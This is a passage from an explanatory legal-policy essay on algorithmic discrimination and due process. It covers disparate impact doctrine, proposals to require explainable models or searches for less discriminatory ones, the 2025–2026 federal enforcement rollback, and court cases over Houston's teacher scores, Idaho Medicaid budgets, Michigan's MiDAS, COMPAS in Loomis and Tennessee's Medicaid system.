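Some legal scholars want to require an understandable relationship whenever a model has unequal effects. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim argues that courts will miss the real sources of bias in data mining if they apply existing doctrine mechanically. She reads Title VII as directly prohibiting "classification bias", which is sorting people in ways that worsen disadvantage along lines such as race or sex. According to Selbst and Barocas, Kim thinks the browser finding is either explained by an unobserved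 characteristic or a coincidence. If nobody can sensibly explain the connection and the model has a disparate impact, she would make the model illegal.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, reach a similar result through a fictional court opinion set in an imaginary US state named after the film *Zootopia*. The state is inhabited by animals, and its police department has a history of discriminating against herbivores. The department trains a model on thousands of facts about its officers, excluding their species, and uses it to predict how well applicants will perform. One of these facts is the officer's favorite song by a certain pop singer, and choosing the right song can add 1.8 points to an otherwise identical applicant's score. After adopting the model, the department hires almost no herbivores.

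The opinion includes four officers who represent the whole set of records:

| Officer | Diet | Actual performance | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

The scores are right on average. Officers who score 100 perform at 100 on average, and those who score 150 perform at 150. But the model gives every carnivore the same score and every herbivore a lower one, so the scores reflect only diet. With a hiring threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

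Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that a department that hired only carnivores would plainly break the law, even if carnivores did perform better on average. It should not be able to do the same thing indirectly by inferring applicants' diets from songs and home addresses. They would therefore require the department to explain why its model predicts performance, not just show that it does. The department has the data and chose the method, so it should bear the consequences of not understanding the result. This requirement would apply only when a model built by an algorithm has an unequal effect. It would apply regardless of what the employer knew, because otherwise employers would have a reason to avoid finding out.

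A song could pass this test if research showed that fast music makes officers exercise more and that fitter officers catch more suspects. The song would then be a sign of motivation rather than diet, and the department might do better to measure motivation directly.

### Another hidden characteristic

Selbst and Barocas object that the model might have found a latent variable, neither diet nor anything else people can name, that affects both musical taste and police work. A legal presumption that any unexplained link is a link to a protected group would sometimes condemn a strange but legitimate result.

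In a simple linear model, an analyst can check for the problem in the police example without any story at all. Let $x$ be 1 for officers who like the song and 0 for the rest, let $g$ be 1 for carnivores and 0 for herbivores, and let performance be

$$y = a + bx + cg$$

If the analyst leaves out diet, the weight on the song changes from $b$ to

$$\tilde{b} = b + c\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the share of carnivores among the song's fans minus their share among everyone else. The term $c\,\delta$ is the part of the song's weight that really comes from diet. Suppose carnivores perform 50 points better than herbivores with the same taste in music. If the song were the only feature, its 1.8 points could come entirely from diet if carnivores made up 51.8 percent of its fans and 48.2 percent of everyone else, since 50 × 0.036 = 1.8. With so small a difference in taste, nobody would think of the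 song as a carnivore's song.

If the song were worth 5 points instead, 3.2 of them would come from something other than diet. The department would know that the song was not merely a proxy, though it still would not know what the song measured. This calculation requires records of diet for testing, and a real employer would need records of race. Most real models also have many interacting features, which would make the separation harder. Still, the calculation provides evidence that addresses much of Grimmelmann and Westreich's worry, and a court could ask for it before asking for an explanation.

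### Two answers from the same engineer

Selbst and Barocas test the proposals with an imagined lawsuit. A lender uses social media data that reliably predict default, though the reason is not obvious. Journalists discover that the model has a disparate impact by race, and rejected Black applicants sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and she can only answer that "the data says so". According to Selbst and Barocas, the lender would lose under an intuition-based rule because it has not shown business necessity.

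In the other version, the lender has kept records of how it built the model. The engineer can say that her team tried the model with and without social media data, and that the version with it had the smaller disparity. Or she might show from the records that the team considered more intuitive features but found them too difficult or expensive to measure. Either answer gives the court a reason why the lender used social media activity, even though it doesn't explain why that activity predicts default.

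Suppose the model without social media data approves 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, and the model with the data approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. Both have a disparate impact. If a court banned the unexplained data, the lender would go back to the first model and deny loans to 15 more of every 100 Black applicants. It is hard to see why an anti-discrimination law should require that.

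Selbst and Barocas add in a footnote that the engineer could have invented a story, for instance that people with low credit scores tend to have friends with low scores. Such a story might have been enough to win the case even if it was false. The data scientists readily explained false charts of income, which suggests that lenders could usually come up with such a story.

This is somewhat unfair to Grimmelmann and Westreich. In their example, the police department would need "empirically validated evidence" that fast music leads officers to exercise, so a plausible guess would not be enough. They also say they do not "absolutely" require a causal explanation in every case, which leaves more room for other evidence than Selbst and Barocas's account suggests. But they also refuse to accept "an incomprehensible model as a business necessity", so the engineer with no explanation would still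 have difficulty in court.

The engineer's better answer has weaknesses too. The lender chose the model it used for comparison, and almost any feature can look helpful next to a bad enough alternative. Her team may have stopped at the first version that reduced the gap, when another would have reduced it further. Reducing the disparity does not by itself show that the rest is necessary. Selbst and Barocas accept that neither of her justifications is automatically sufficient, and that cost in particular is a difficult excuse to assess.

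Selbst and Barocas also concede that neither intuition nor documentation will be enough to assess some models. Courts will still have to decide cases about those models. Grimmelmann and Westreich would have them rule against the party that built the model, but Selbst and Barocas do not really offer a rule. Their objection is strongest against making a sensible explanation the only acceptable defense. It gives much less support for making rejected applicants bear the risk when the lender has neither an explanation nor good records.

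### Can anyone find discrimination in the inputs?

Kim's proposal depends on examining a model's features. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, doubts that this can show whether a machine-learned model discriminates. She cites a man who complained that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis thinks such a reply proves very little, because other facts about a person can reveal their gender.

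To test this, she built a hypothetical mortgage lender. The applications were real ones collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, each with more than 40 variables. She simulated the defaults by modeling which applications lenders had turned down and then scaling the results to match public default statistics. She trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants and applied it to 2,000 others. Race was not an input to the model, but it still rated a higher proportion of white applicants as low risk.

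Gillis then considered three ways of controlling the inputs:

| Approach | What she found |
|---|---|
| Leave out protected characteristics | The remaining variables could predict age and marital status, and leaving out race could increase price disparities |
| Leave out proxies as well | Ordinary mortgage variables predicted race better than zip codes did |
| Allow only approved features | Predictions became much less accurate, and the approved features could still act as proxies |

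Familiar variables such as income and debts, taken together, revealed more about race than zip codes did. Most people would see nothing odd about a mortgage lender considering those variables, but would suspect a zip code of being a proxy for race. A model that works largely by identifying race could therefore satisfy a rule that requires intuitive features.

A model could treat groups more equally by using race. In a hypothetical example, a short credit history signals more risk for white borrowers than for Black borrowers, many of whom have paid rent reliably without building up a credit record.

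| | Number of borrowers | Actual risk of default | Prediction without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, short history | 100 | 10% | 7% |
| White, long history | 700 | 2% | 2% |
| Black, short history | 100 | 4% | 7% |
| Black, long history | 100 | 2% | 2% |

A model that does not use race predicts 7 percent, the group's average, for everyone with a short history. Its average prediction is about 2.6 percent for white borrowers and 4.5 percent for Black borrowers. A model that used race would predict 3 percent for both groups. US law treats using race in this way as disparate treatment, so the lender could not simply switch to the better model. It could instead collect rent records, which would provide much of the same information.

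Some of Gillis's results are better supported than others. The relationships between race, age, marital status and the other variables come from real applications. The findings about price disparities and accuracy depend on simulated defaults, which she derived partly from lenders' past decisions, and those decisions may have been biased. These findings show what can happen, but not how often or by how much.

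Gillis would have regulators examine outcomes instead. A regulator would run each lender's pricing rule on the same set of hypothetical borrowers to check whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and whether the rule widens or narrows the gaps left by the lender's earlier method. This is close to the comparison in the engineer's records, except that an outsider chooses the borrowers and can repeat the test. She leaves the exact legal standard open because people disagree about what counts as discrimination. The regulator would still have to decide, for example, whether two people with equal incomes but different credit histories are similar.

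### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Outcome tests can also help with the last step of a disparate impact case. Kim and Barocas, who disagree about intuitive features, worked on this problem with Emily Black, Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they note that many models can predict an outcome about equally well. Those models may affect protected groups quite differently, so a developer that stops at the first accurate one could be causing a disparity for no benefit. They argue that companies such as lenders and employers should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models before putting any model into use.

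The search can be written as a problem in optimization. If $f_0$ is the lender's current model, $D(f)$ is the disparity a model produces and $L(f)$ is its rate of error, the lender looks for

$$\min_f D(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(f) \leq L(f_0) + \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the lender must tolerate. In the invented results below, model B is clearly better than A if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.1 percentage points. It is much less clear whether the law should make the lender use C.

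| Model | Wrong predictions | White approval rate | Black approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 8.0% | 60% | 36% |
| B | 8.1% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 9.0% | 60% | 51% |

A person can compare these models without understanding their features. A plaintiff who could not say what browser choice measures might still show that a different model would have worked as well as the lender's, with a smaller gap between groups. But she usually lacks the lender's data, so the lender has to search for such a model or let someone else do it.

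Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method in 2024 that either finds a less discriminatory linear model or certifies that none exists within set limits on performance. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Barocas later identified a problem with defining a less discriminatory model in purely numerical terms. Anyone who knows which borrowers repaid can always construct a rule that would have been more accurate and more equal for those borrowers, but that rule may be useless for the next group. The three researchers conclude that courts need data that was not used to find the rule, along with some standard of reasonable effort.

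The online lender Upstart ran into the problem of choosing $\varepsilon$ when it let the law firm Relman Colfax review its model for discrimination. The firm found an alternative model with smaller disparities, but Upstart declined to adopt it because it might be less accurate. The two had not resolved the disagreement when the firm published its final report in 2024.

The search also carries a legal risk, because developers need data on race to measure the disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters in New Haven after the city threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. Barocas and Selbst worried in their 2016 article that a company that corrected its model for race might face the same objection. A developer that compares models before using any of them is in a better position than New Haven because it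 takes nothing away from people who have already passed a test. But companies cannot be sure that courts will accept the distinction.

### The federal retreat

Much of this discussion assumes that someone will enforce the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. The OCC, which had asked for "understandable" variables, stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) moved to close its remaining disparate impact charges by the end of September.

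In 2026 the CFPB went further and changed Regulation B itself. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the agency ended liability for lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying for credit, and prohibited some special lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

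The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, for which Rouzer writes, represents them. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces credit discrimination law against many nonbank lenders, had stopped bringing disparate impact claims by August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

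These decisions affect some kinds of claims more than others. Congress put disparate impact into the text of Title VII, so job applicants can still sue employers even if the EEOC will not. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Claims about other loans have weaker legal support, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows such claims. When Selbst and Barocas wrote, most federal appeals courts that had considered the question had allowed them.

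Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could disagree with the CFPB. But the act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So a lender might escape liability for what it did while the new version of Regulation B was in force, although plaintiffs would no doubt dispute how far that protection extends.

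### States and private plaintiffs

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California legislators passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement against lending and housing discrimination, as Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

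A Massachusetts case resembles the imagined lawsuit. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the default rate of each applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. A college's default rate has a fairly intuitive connection to repayment, so a rule against nonintuitive features would probably have allowed it.

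*Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case mentioned at the beginning, shows what private plaintiffs can do. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. She accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The order of June 2026 added claims under California law, which do not depend on federal agencies.

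Mobley had an advantage over an applicant with a single rejection notice because so many employers used Workday. He could point to a long series of rejections and argue that they had a common cause without knowing which features the software used. If the case reaches the question of business necessity, Workday or its customers may have to say what their models measure, and a court may have to decide whether a correlation is an adequate justification.

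### What remains of the courtroom argument

Selbst and Barocas wrote that a judge would "reasonably" accept disparate impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and their imagined lawsuit depends on this. Today the lender's lawyers would first ask the judge to dismiss the case. If they succeeded, the engineer would never testify, and nobody outside the company would see her records, even if they were excellent.

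The change does not affect Selbst and Barocas's reasoning about explanation, but they rely partly on litigation to give outsiders access to a company's records. Without a realistic threat of a lawsuit, a lender also has less reason to create those records or to look for a model with a smaller disparity.

After the rollback, most federal credit claims must rest on disparate treatment, which a notice of reasons reveals only if the lender admits it. A lender that deliberately uses a proxy still breaks the law, but an applicant would have to prove that the use was deliberate. The best evidence would probably be a record of why the lender chose the feature, and applicants now have fewer ways to get that record.

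## Due process when government decides

Selbst and Barocas set due process aside because their article concerns private companies. But an agency's model can be as inscrutable or nonintuitive as a lender's. Other legal scholars have asked how much the constitutional right to fair procedure protects people when a computer makes the decision.

### Notice, reasons and a hearing

Due process protects life, liberty and property, and property includes more than land and money. People who receive a benefit that a statute promises to everyone who qualifies have a property interest in that benefit. Public school teachers whose contracts protect them from dismissal without good cause have a property interest in their jobs. An outside applicant for a government job usually has no such interest.

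In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must tell a recipient why it plans to stop her payments and give her a hearing first. At the hearing, she can present evidence and question the witnesses against her. The decision-maker must be impartial and must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

Not everyone gets a hearing this thorough. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after an agency reviewed his file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him, since he had been able to respond in writing and could still have a hearing afterwards. Courts have since decided how much procedure someone is owed by weighing three factors:

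- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government, including in money and staff time

An older distinction, between decisions about individuals and rules that affect everybody, matters just as much for models. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear from property owners before charging them for street paving, because the amount depended on each owner's circumstances. But in 1915, after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, the Court held that individual owners had no right to a hearing, because a rule that affects everybody is a matter for politics. A benefits recipient can therefore usually insist on a hearing about the facts of her own case, but not about whether the rule is a good one.

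### What inscrutability does to each safeguard

Suppose a state agency uses a machine-learned model to estimate the risk that food assistance recipients are committing fraud. The model has 2,000 interacting features, and the agency suspends anyone who scores above 90. One recipient gets a letter saying she scored 93.

She learns from the letter what happened, but it contains no fact she can dispute. The agency could use a post hoc method to add four reasons, but a different method might have produced four others. If she asks for a hearing anyway, she will not know what evidence to bring. Even if she found a mistake in her file, she could not show that it had affected her score.

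She also has nobody to question who can explain her score. The caseworker knows only the score, and the engineer may know how the agency built the model but not why it gave her a 93. The hearing officer might defer to the computer, a tendency called automation bias. If she appeals to a court, the judge will have no reasoning to review.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described most of these problems before agencies made much use of machine learning. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she studied programs with rules written by people, such as Colorado's system for deciding who qualified for public benefits. The system's programmers changed more than 900 rules while translating them into code. In 2005, the system sent one family 71 conflicting notices within six months about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

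Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could entitle her to more food stamps, but the computer classifies her as not homeless. A caseworker might have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer might have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. If the caseworker made a mistake about the facts, due process entitles her to a hearing. If the programmer made a new rule, the public should have had a chance to comment on it first. She cannot find out which happened because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision.

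Citron would require an audit trail, a record of every fact and rule the computer used. She would train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. Agencies would have to publish their source code and test it on invented cases. She would not automate decisions under policies that call for human discretion.

An audit trail would probably have solved the homeless woman's problem. It would do much less for the recipient who scored 93, because a complete record of how 2,000 features combined would be accurate but unreadable. That recipient would need an expert, and Citron thinks courts applying Mathews would usually find experts too expensive.

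Citron objects that this calculation leaves out most of the benefit. Suppose an expert costs $60,000 and has a one-in-three chance of finding a mistake that cost the recipient $3,000. If $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the loss and $C$ the expert's fee, the expected benefit to her is

$$pV = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3{,}000 = 1{,}000 < C = 60{,}000$$

A court looking only at her case would refuse. But if the same mistake affected $N = 500$ people, correcting the software once would help all of them:

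$$pNV = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 500 \times 3{,}000 = 500{,}000 > C$$

This seems right for a mistake in a written rule. With a machine-learned model, the expert may find that one recipient's score is wrong without finding any line of code to correct, so the benefit to other people is less certain.

### A rule that leaves nothing to argue about

Now suppose the agency follows a simple rule and suspends recipients who make large, unexplained bank deposits. The recipient can bring a letter showing that her deposit was an insurance payment after a fire. She does not dispute the deposit or the rule, but she can show that the reason for the rule does not apply to her.

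If the agency instead suspends people who renew their benefits after midnight, because such people committed fraud more often in the past, understanding the rule does not help her contest her suspension. She did renew after midnight. She could say that she works a night shift, but nobody can tell whether that makes her an exception, because nobody knows why late renewal is associated with fraud. Under the 1915 decision, she also has no right to a hearing on whether the rule makes sense. A hearing on her own case would therefore be useless to her, even with flawless notice and an unbiased hearing officer.

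A court could strike down a rule with no rational connection to a legitimate purpose, but a reliable correlation would probably satisfy that test. So nonintuitive rules may be harder to challenge under due process than inscrutable ones.

Search warrants raise the same problem under a different part of the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment requires police to have probable cause before a judge issues a warrant. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a Contraband Detector that uses more than 100 variables to find homes with illegal weapons. It displays an address in New York without giving a reason. About 80 percent of the homes it picks contain illegal weapons. Brennan-Marquez uses the example to ask whether a judge should sign the warrant.

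Brennan-Marquez argues that the detector's output alone does not establish probable cause, which depends on plausibility as well as probability. The police must be able to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, so that a judge can compare that explanation with the best innocent one and consider whether it fits other legal values. He would let police use the output as one fact among others, as they use a drug-sniffing dog, but only if people can understand how the detector reached it. This condition excludes a tool that is transparent but too complex to trace.

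He also considers a hypothetical case where the explanation is obvious, in which 80 percent of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity turn out to be drug factories. He would still refuse a warrant on that fact alone, because heavy use has many innocent explanations. Courts seem to share his reluctance. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, writes that they have consistently found statistical likelihood too general to justify suspicion of a particular person.

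In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, published a year before his article with Barocas, Selbst (2017) replies to Brennan-Marquez. He agrees that probable cause is about more than probability, but thinks the Contraband Detector could not exist. People could test a real detector by changing its inputs and watching the output, and its engineers could tell the judge what data they used and what they assumed. The probability would also change as police added information, such as whether the address was a house or an apartment. Selbst therefore thinks the useful question is which kind of explanation a judge should demand, and like Brennan-Marquez, he would not accept "the data says so."

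Testing would make the detector less inscrutable. It might show, for example, that the detector flagged the address mainly because of when the residents put out their trash. But that rule would be nonintuitive, and Brennan-Marquez's objection would be as strong as before, because the judge would still have neither an innocent explanation nor a suspicious one to compare.

Selbst has a better answer about electricity, which is that a model can learn to tell innocent heavy users from drug factories if it has some other fact that distinguishes them. But this works only for innocent explanations that appear in the training data. A potter with the only large kiln in the city would still need to explain her electricity use to a person.

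### Does existing law already allow for this?

Coglianese and Lehr (2018) are the most optimistic of these scholars. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, they argue that an agency can satisfy the law by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, without accounting for every calculation. The Mathews test supports them in one respect. It is largely about avoiding mistakes, so its second factor should favor a model that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that responsible use of machine learning might serve the values of administrative law better than current practice does.

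That is a serious argument, since human officials make many mistakes and do not always give their real reasons. But a hearing is supposed to catch errors after they occur, and a model can make that harder. Suppose caseworkers wrongly cut off 1,000 people a year and hearings correct half of these decisions, leaving 500 mistakes. If a model wrongly cuts off only 600 people, but its decisions are so hard to challenge that hearings correct just a tenth of the mistakes, 540 remain. The model is more accurate, but more people wrongly lose their benefits after hearings. An agency would need to know both how many mistakes its model makes and how many of them hearings correct before it could say that the model had reduced the risk of error.

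*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* is more critical of current doctrine and proposes a way to get some of this information. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the tool. If officials denied 18 percent of 500 such cases while the tool denied 30 percent of the rest, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. People could see that something was wrong without understanding the tool. But the officials might be the ones making mistakes, so someone would have to examine the cases closely. A recipient would still not know whether the tool had been right about her.

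Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) examines officials' own need for explanations. In a typical program, a legislature sets the goals, an agency turns them into criteria, and caseworkers apply the criteria. Each group has to explain things to the others. A caseworker who knows that a rule about bank deposits is meant to find hidden income can recognize an insurance payment as an exception and tell the agency that its rule needs one, but she cannot do this with a risk score.

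Strandburg thinks agencies can make up for much of this by explaining the parts of the process that people can understand, such as what the tool is for and how developers designed it. On this point she agrees with Coglianese and Lehr, but she sees two lasting problems. People will find it harder to tell whether an inscrutable rule will work in unusual or new situations, and data scientists will find it harder to work with subject experts. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma illustrates both problems, because doctors recognized the danger only when they could read the rule.

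In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Deeks proposes that judges decide case by case what explanation is enough. A defendant facing prison might need a different kind of explanation than an agency defending a regulation. If judges regularly asked for explanations, agencies would start to demand them from developers before anyone sued. She also thinks sentencing judges have their own reasons to ask, since they have to justify their sentences and want to avoid reversal.

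This approach is flexible, but it depends on people bringing cases and judges asking hard questions. A recipient who gets an uninformative letter may never sue. And when the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, the risk score used in sentencing, it did not insist on an explanation of how the score worked.

### Five systems in court

From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, Houston's school district relied heavily on "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher improved students' test results, and could dismiss teachers because of them. The SAS Institute, a private company, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS. Its formula was proprietary, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it worked, according to Education Week (2017). Courthouse News, a legal news service, reported that the district aimed to remove 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.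 The education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of such scores, says in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (2017) that the district dismissed 221 teachers in one year because of their scores.

The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the procedural due process claim go forward because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly fix them, because correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's.

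A much simpler scoring method than EVAAS shows why. Suppose there are four teachers, and each one's score is their class's average gain on a test minus the average gain for all four. Suppose also that somebody recorded teacher A's gain as 12 when it was really 4.

| Teacher | Recorded gain | Score | Correct gain | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +3 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 10 | +1 | 10 | +3 |
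| C | 8 | −1 | 8 | +1 |
| D | 6 | −3 | 6 | −1 |

An error in a colleague's record makes Teacher C look worse than average, and she could not find that error even by checking every fact about her own class.

Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for their use to be rational. He reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools as long as they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal. Teachers therefore gained a possible right to check the calculation, but no right to a better measure of teaching. The district settled in October 2017, before a trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The union, the American Federation of Teachers, said the settlement ended the practice because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

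Idaho uses a formula to cap yearly Medicaid spending for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care at home or in the community. In July 2011 it changed the formula, and many people's budgets fell. People who sued over the cuts said their budgets had dropped by as much as 42 percent, according to Courthouse News. The letters notifying people of their new budgets did not explain the cuts, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret.

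The formula consisted of a constant and a set of weighted facts, much like a scorecard, and the plaintiffs' experts could easily criticize it once they saw it. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, later said that errors had led the state to throw out about two-thirds of the records it meant to use, and that it had built the formula from the rest. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the cuts in 2015. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the trial court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

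The state agreed to build a new system and then chose an assessment tool whose publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023 another judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up progress. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, says the state still has no fair system.

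**Michigan's fraud accusations.** From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS searched Michigan's unemployment records for fraud. One of its methods spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost his job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the next seven. MiDAS would divide his $7,800 by 13 and treat the result as $600 a week in hidden earnings.

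The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated silence as a sign of guilt. The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed the cases:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

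The error rate was much lower when a person was involved, although these may have been different sorts of cases. Officials were still wrong nearly half the time. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency that people could seek damages for violations of due process under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because their calculation was secret. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

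In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of COMPAS risk scores in his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. It accepted the use of sex as a factor because this made the predictions more accurate. The court held that the scores may not determine a sentence and that judges must receive written warnings, including one that the formula is secret. One justice complained in a separate opinion that the court did not understand COMPAS yet had turned down the developer's offer to file a brief.

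Checking the inputs is useful, but Loomis could not tell which ones mattered or whether the company had added them up correctly. A warning that nobody knows how a score works also gives a judge little idea how much to discount the score.

The most recent of these rulings, A.M.C. v. Smith, came in August 2024 and concerned a system costing more than $400 million that Tennessee used to decide who qualified for Medicaid. A federal judge found that the system had failed to load some people's data, placed others in the wrong household and made incorrect decisions. He held that the state had violated due process, Medicaid law and disability law.

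### What did the harm?

| System | Main obstacle | Would disclosure and a clear notice have been enough to challenge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Secrecy | Only with a statistician's help |
| Idaho | No reasons given, secrecy, bad data | Yes, with some expert help |
| Michigan | A false assumption about earnings, notices people never saw | Yes, in most cases |
| Wisconsin | Secrecy | Probably |
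| Tennessee | Errors in data and programming | Yes, in most cases |

Inscrutability was not the main problem in any of these cases. Houston comes closest, because the scores depended on one another and few teachers could have followed the calculation, but an expert with SAS's equations and data could have tried to reproduce the scores. Disclosure alone would not have prevented all the harm. Michigan took people's money before many of them knew they had been accused, and improving the formula would have helped them more than explaining it.

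Secrecy was a central complaint in three of the five. In *Access to Algorithms* (2020), the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba notes that governments frequently refuse to disclose how a system works, claiming that the information is proprietary. She recommends that people make more use of freedom of information laws, which let anyone request a record, including people who have not yet lost a benefit.

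None of the five systems was a typical machine-learned model, so these cases do not contradict Selbst and Barocas on what is special to machine learning. But they are evidence against the view that secrecy is a minor problem, or one that governments have largely solved. People whose benefits an agency is about to cut would often gain more from a readable letter and access to the formula than from any advance in explaining complex models.

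But the tally probably understates the problem of inscrutability. Most of these systems date from before 2017, when agencies relied mainly on hand-written rules and fairly simple statistics. Plaintiffs also tend to win when they can identify a specific mistake, such as spreading six weeks of earnings over thirteen. Someone wrongly suspended by a model with 2,000 interacting features might never find a mistake to show a lawyer, so her case would not appear in a table like this one.

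### Explanations and trust in a court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in November 2026 that seems to support giving more explanations. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales.

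| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the effect to people's sense that the process was fair, as Tyler's work on procedural justice would predict. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanation and trust. The effects are fairly large, but emotional trust stayed below the midpoint of 4, people still leaned toward appealing, and none of them had a real case at stake.

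Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations help people feel that a court takes their concerns seriously. That is a benefit if the court does take them seriously. But the results show how people felt about a ruling, not whether they could tell a sound ruling from a mistaken one. A lower intention to appeal is good only if the people who give up had weak cases.

Suppose courts issue 1,000 unfavorable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. If explaining the rulings reduces that share to 40 percent, equally for right and wrong rulings, courts hear 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, which saves everyone time and money. They also hear 10 fewer appeals against wrong rulings, so 10 people who might have won do not appeal.

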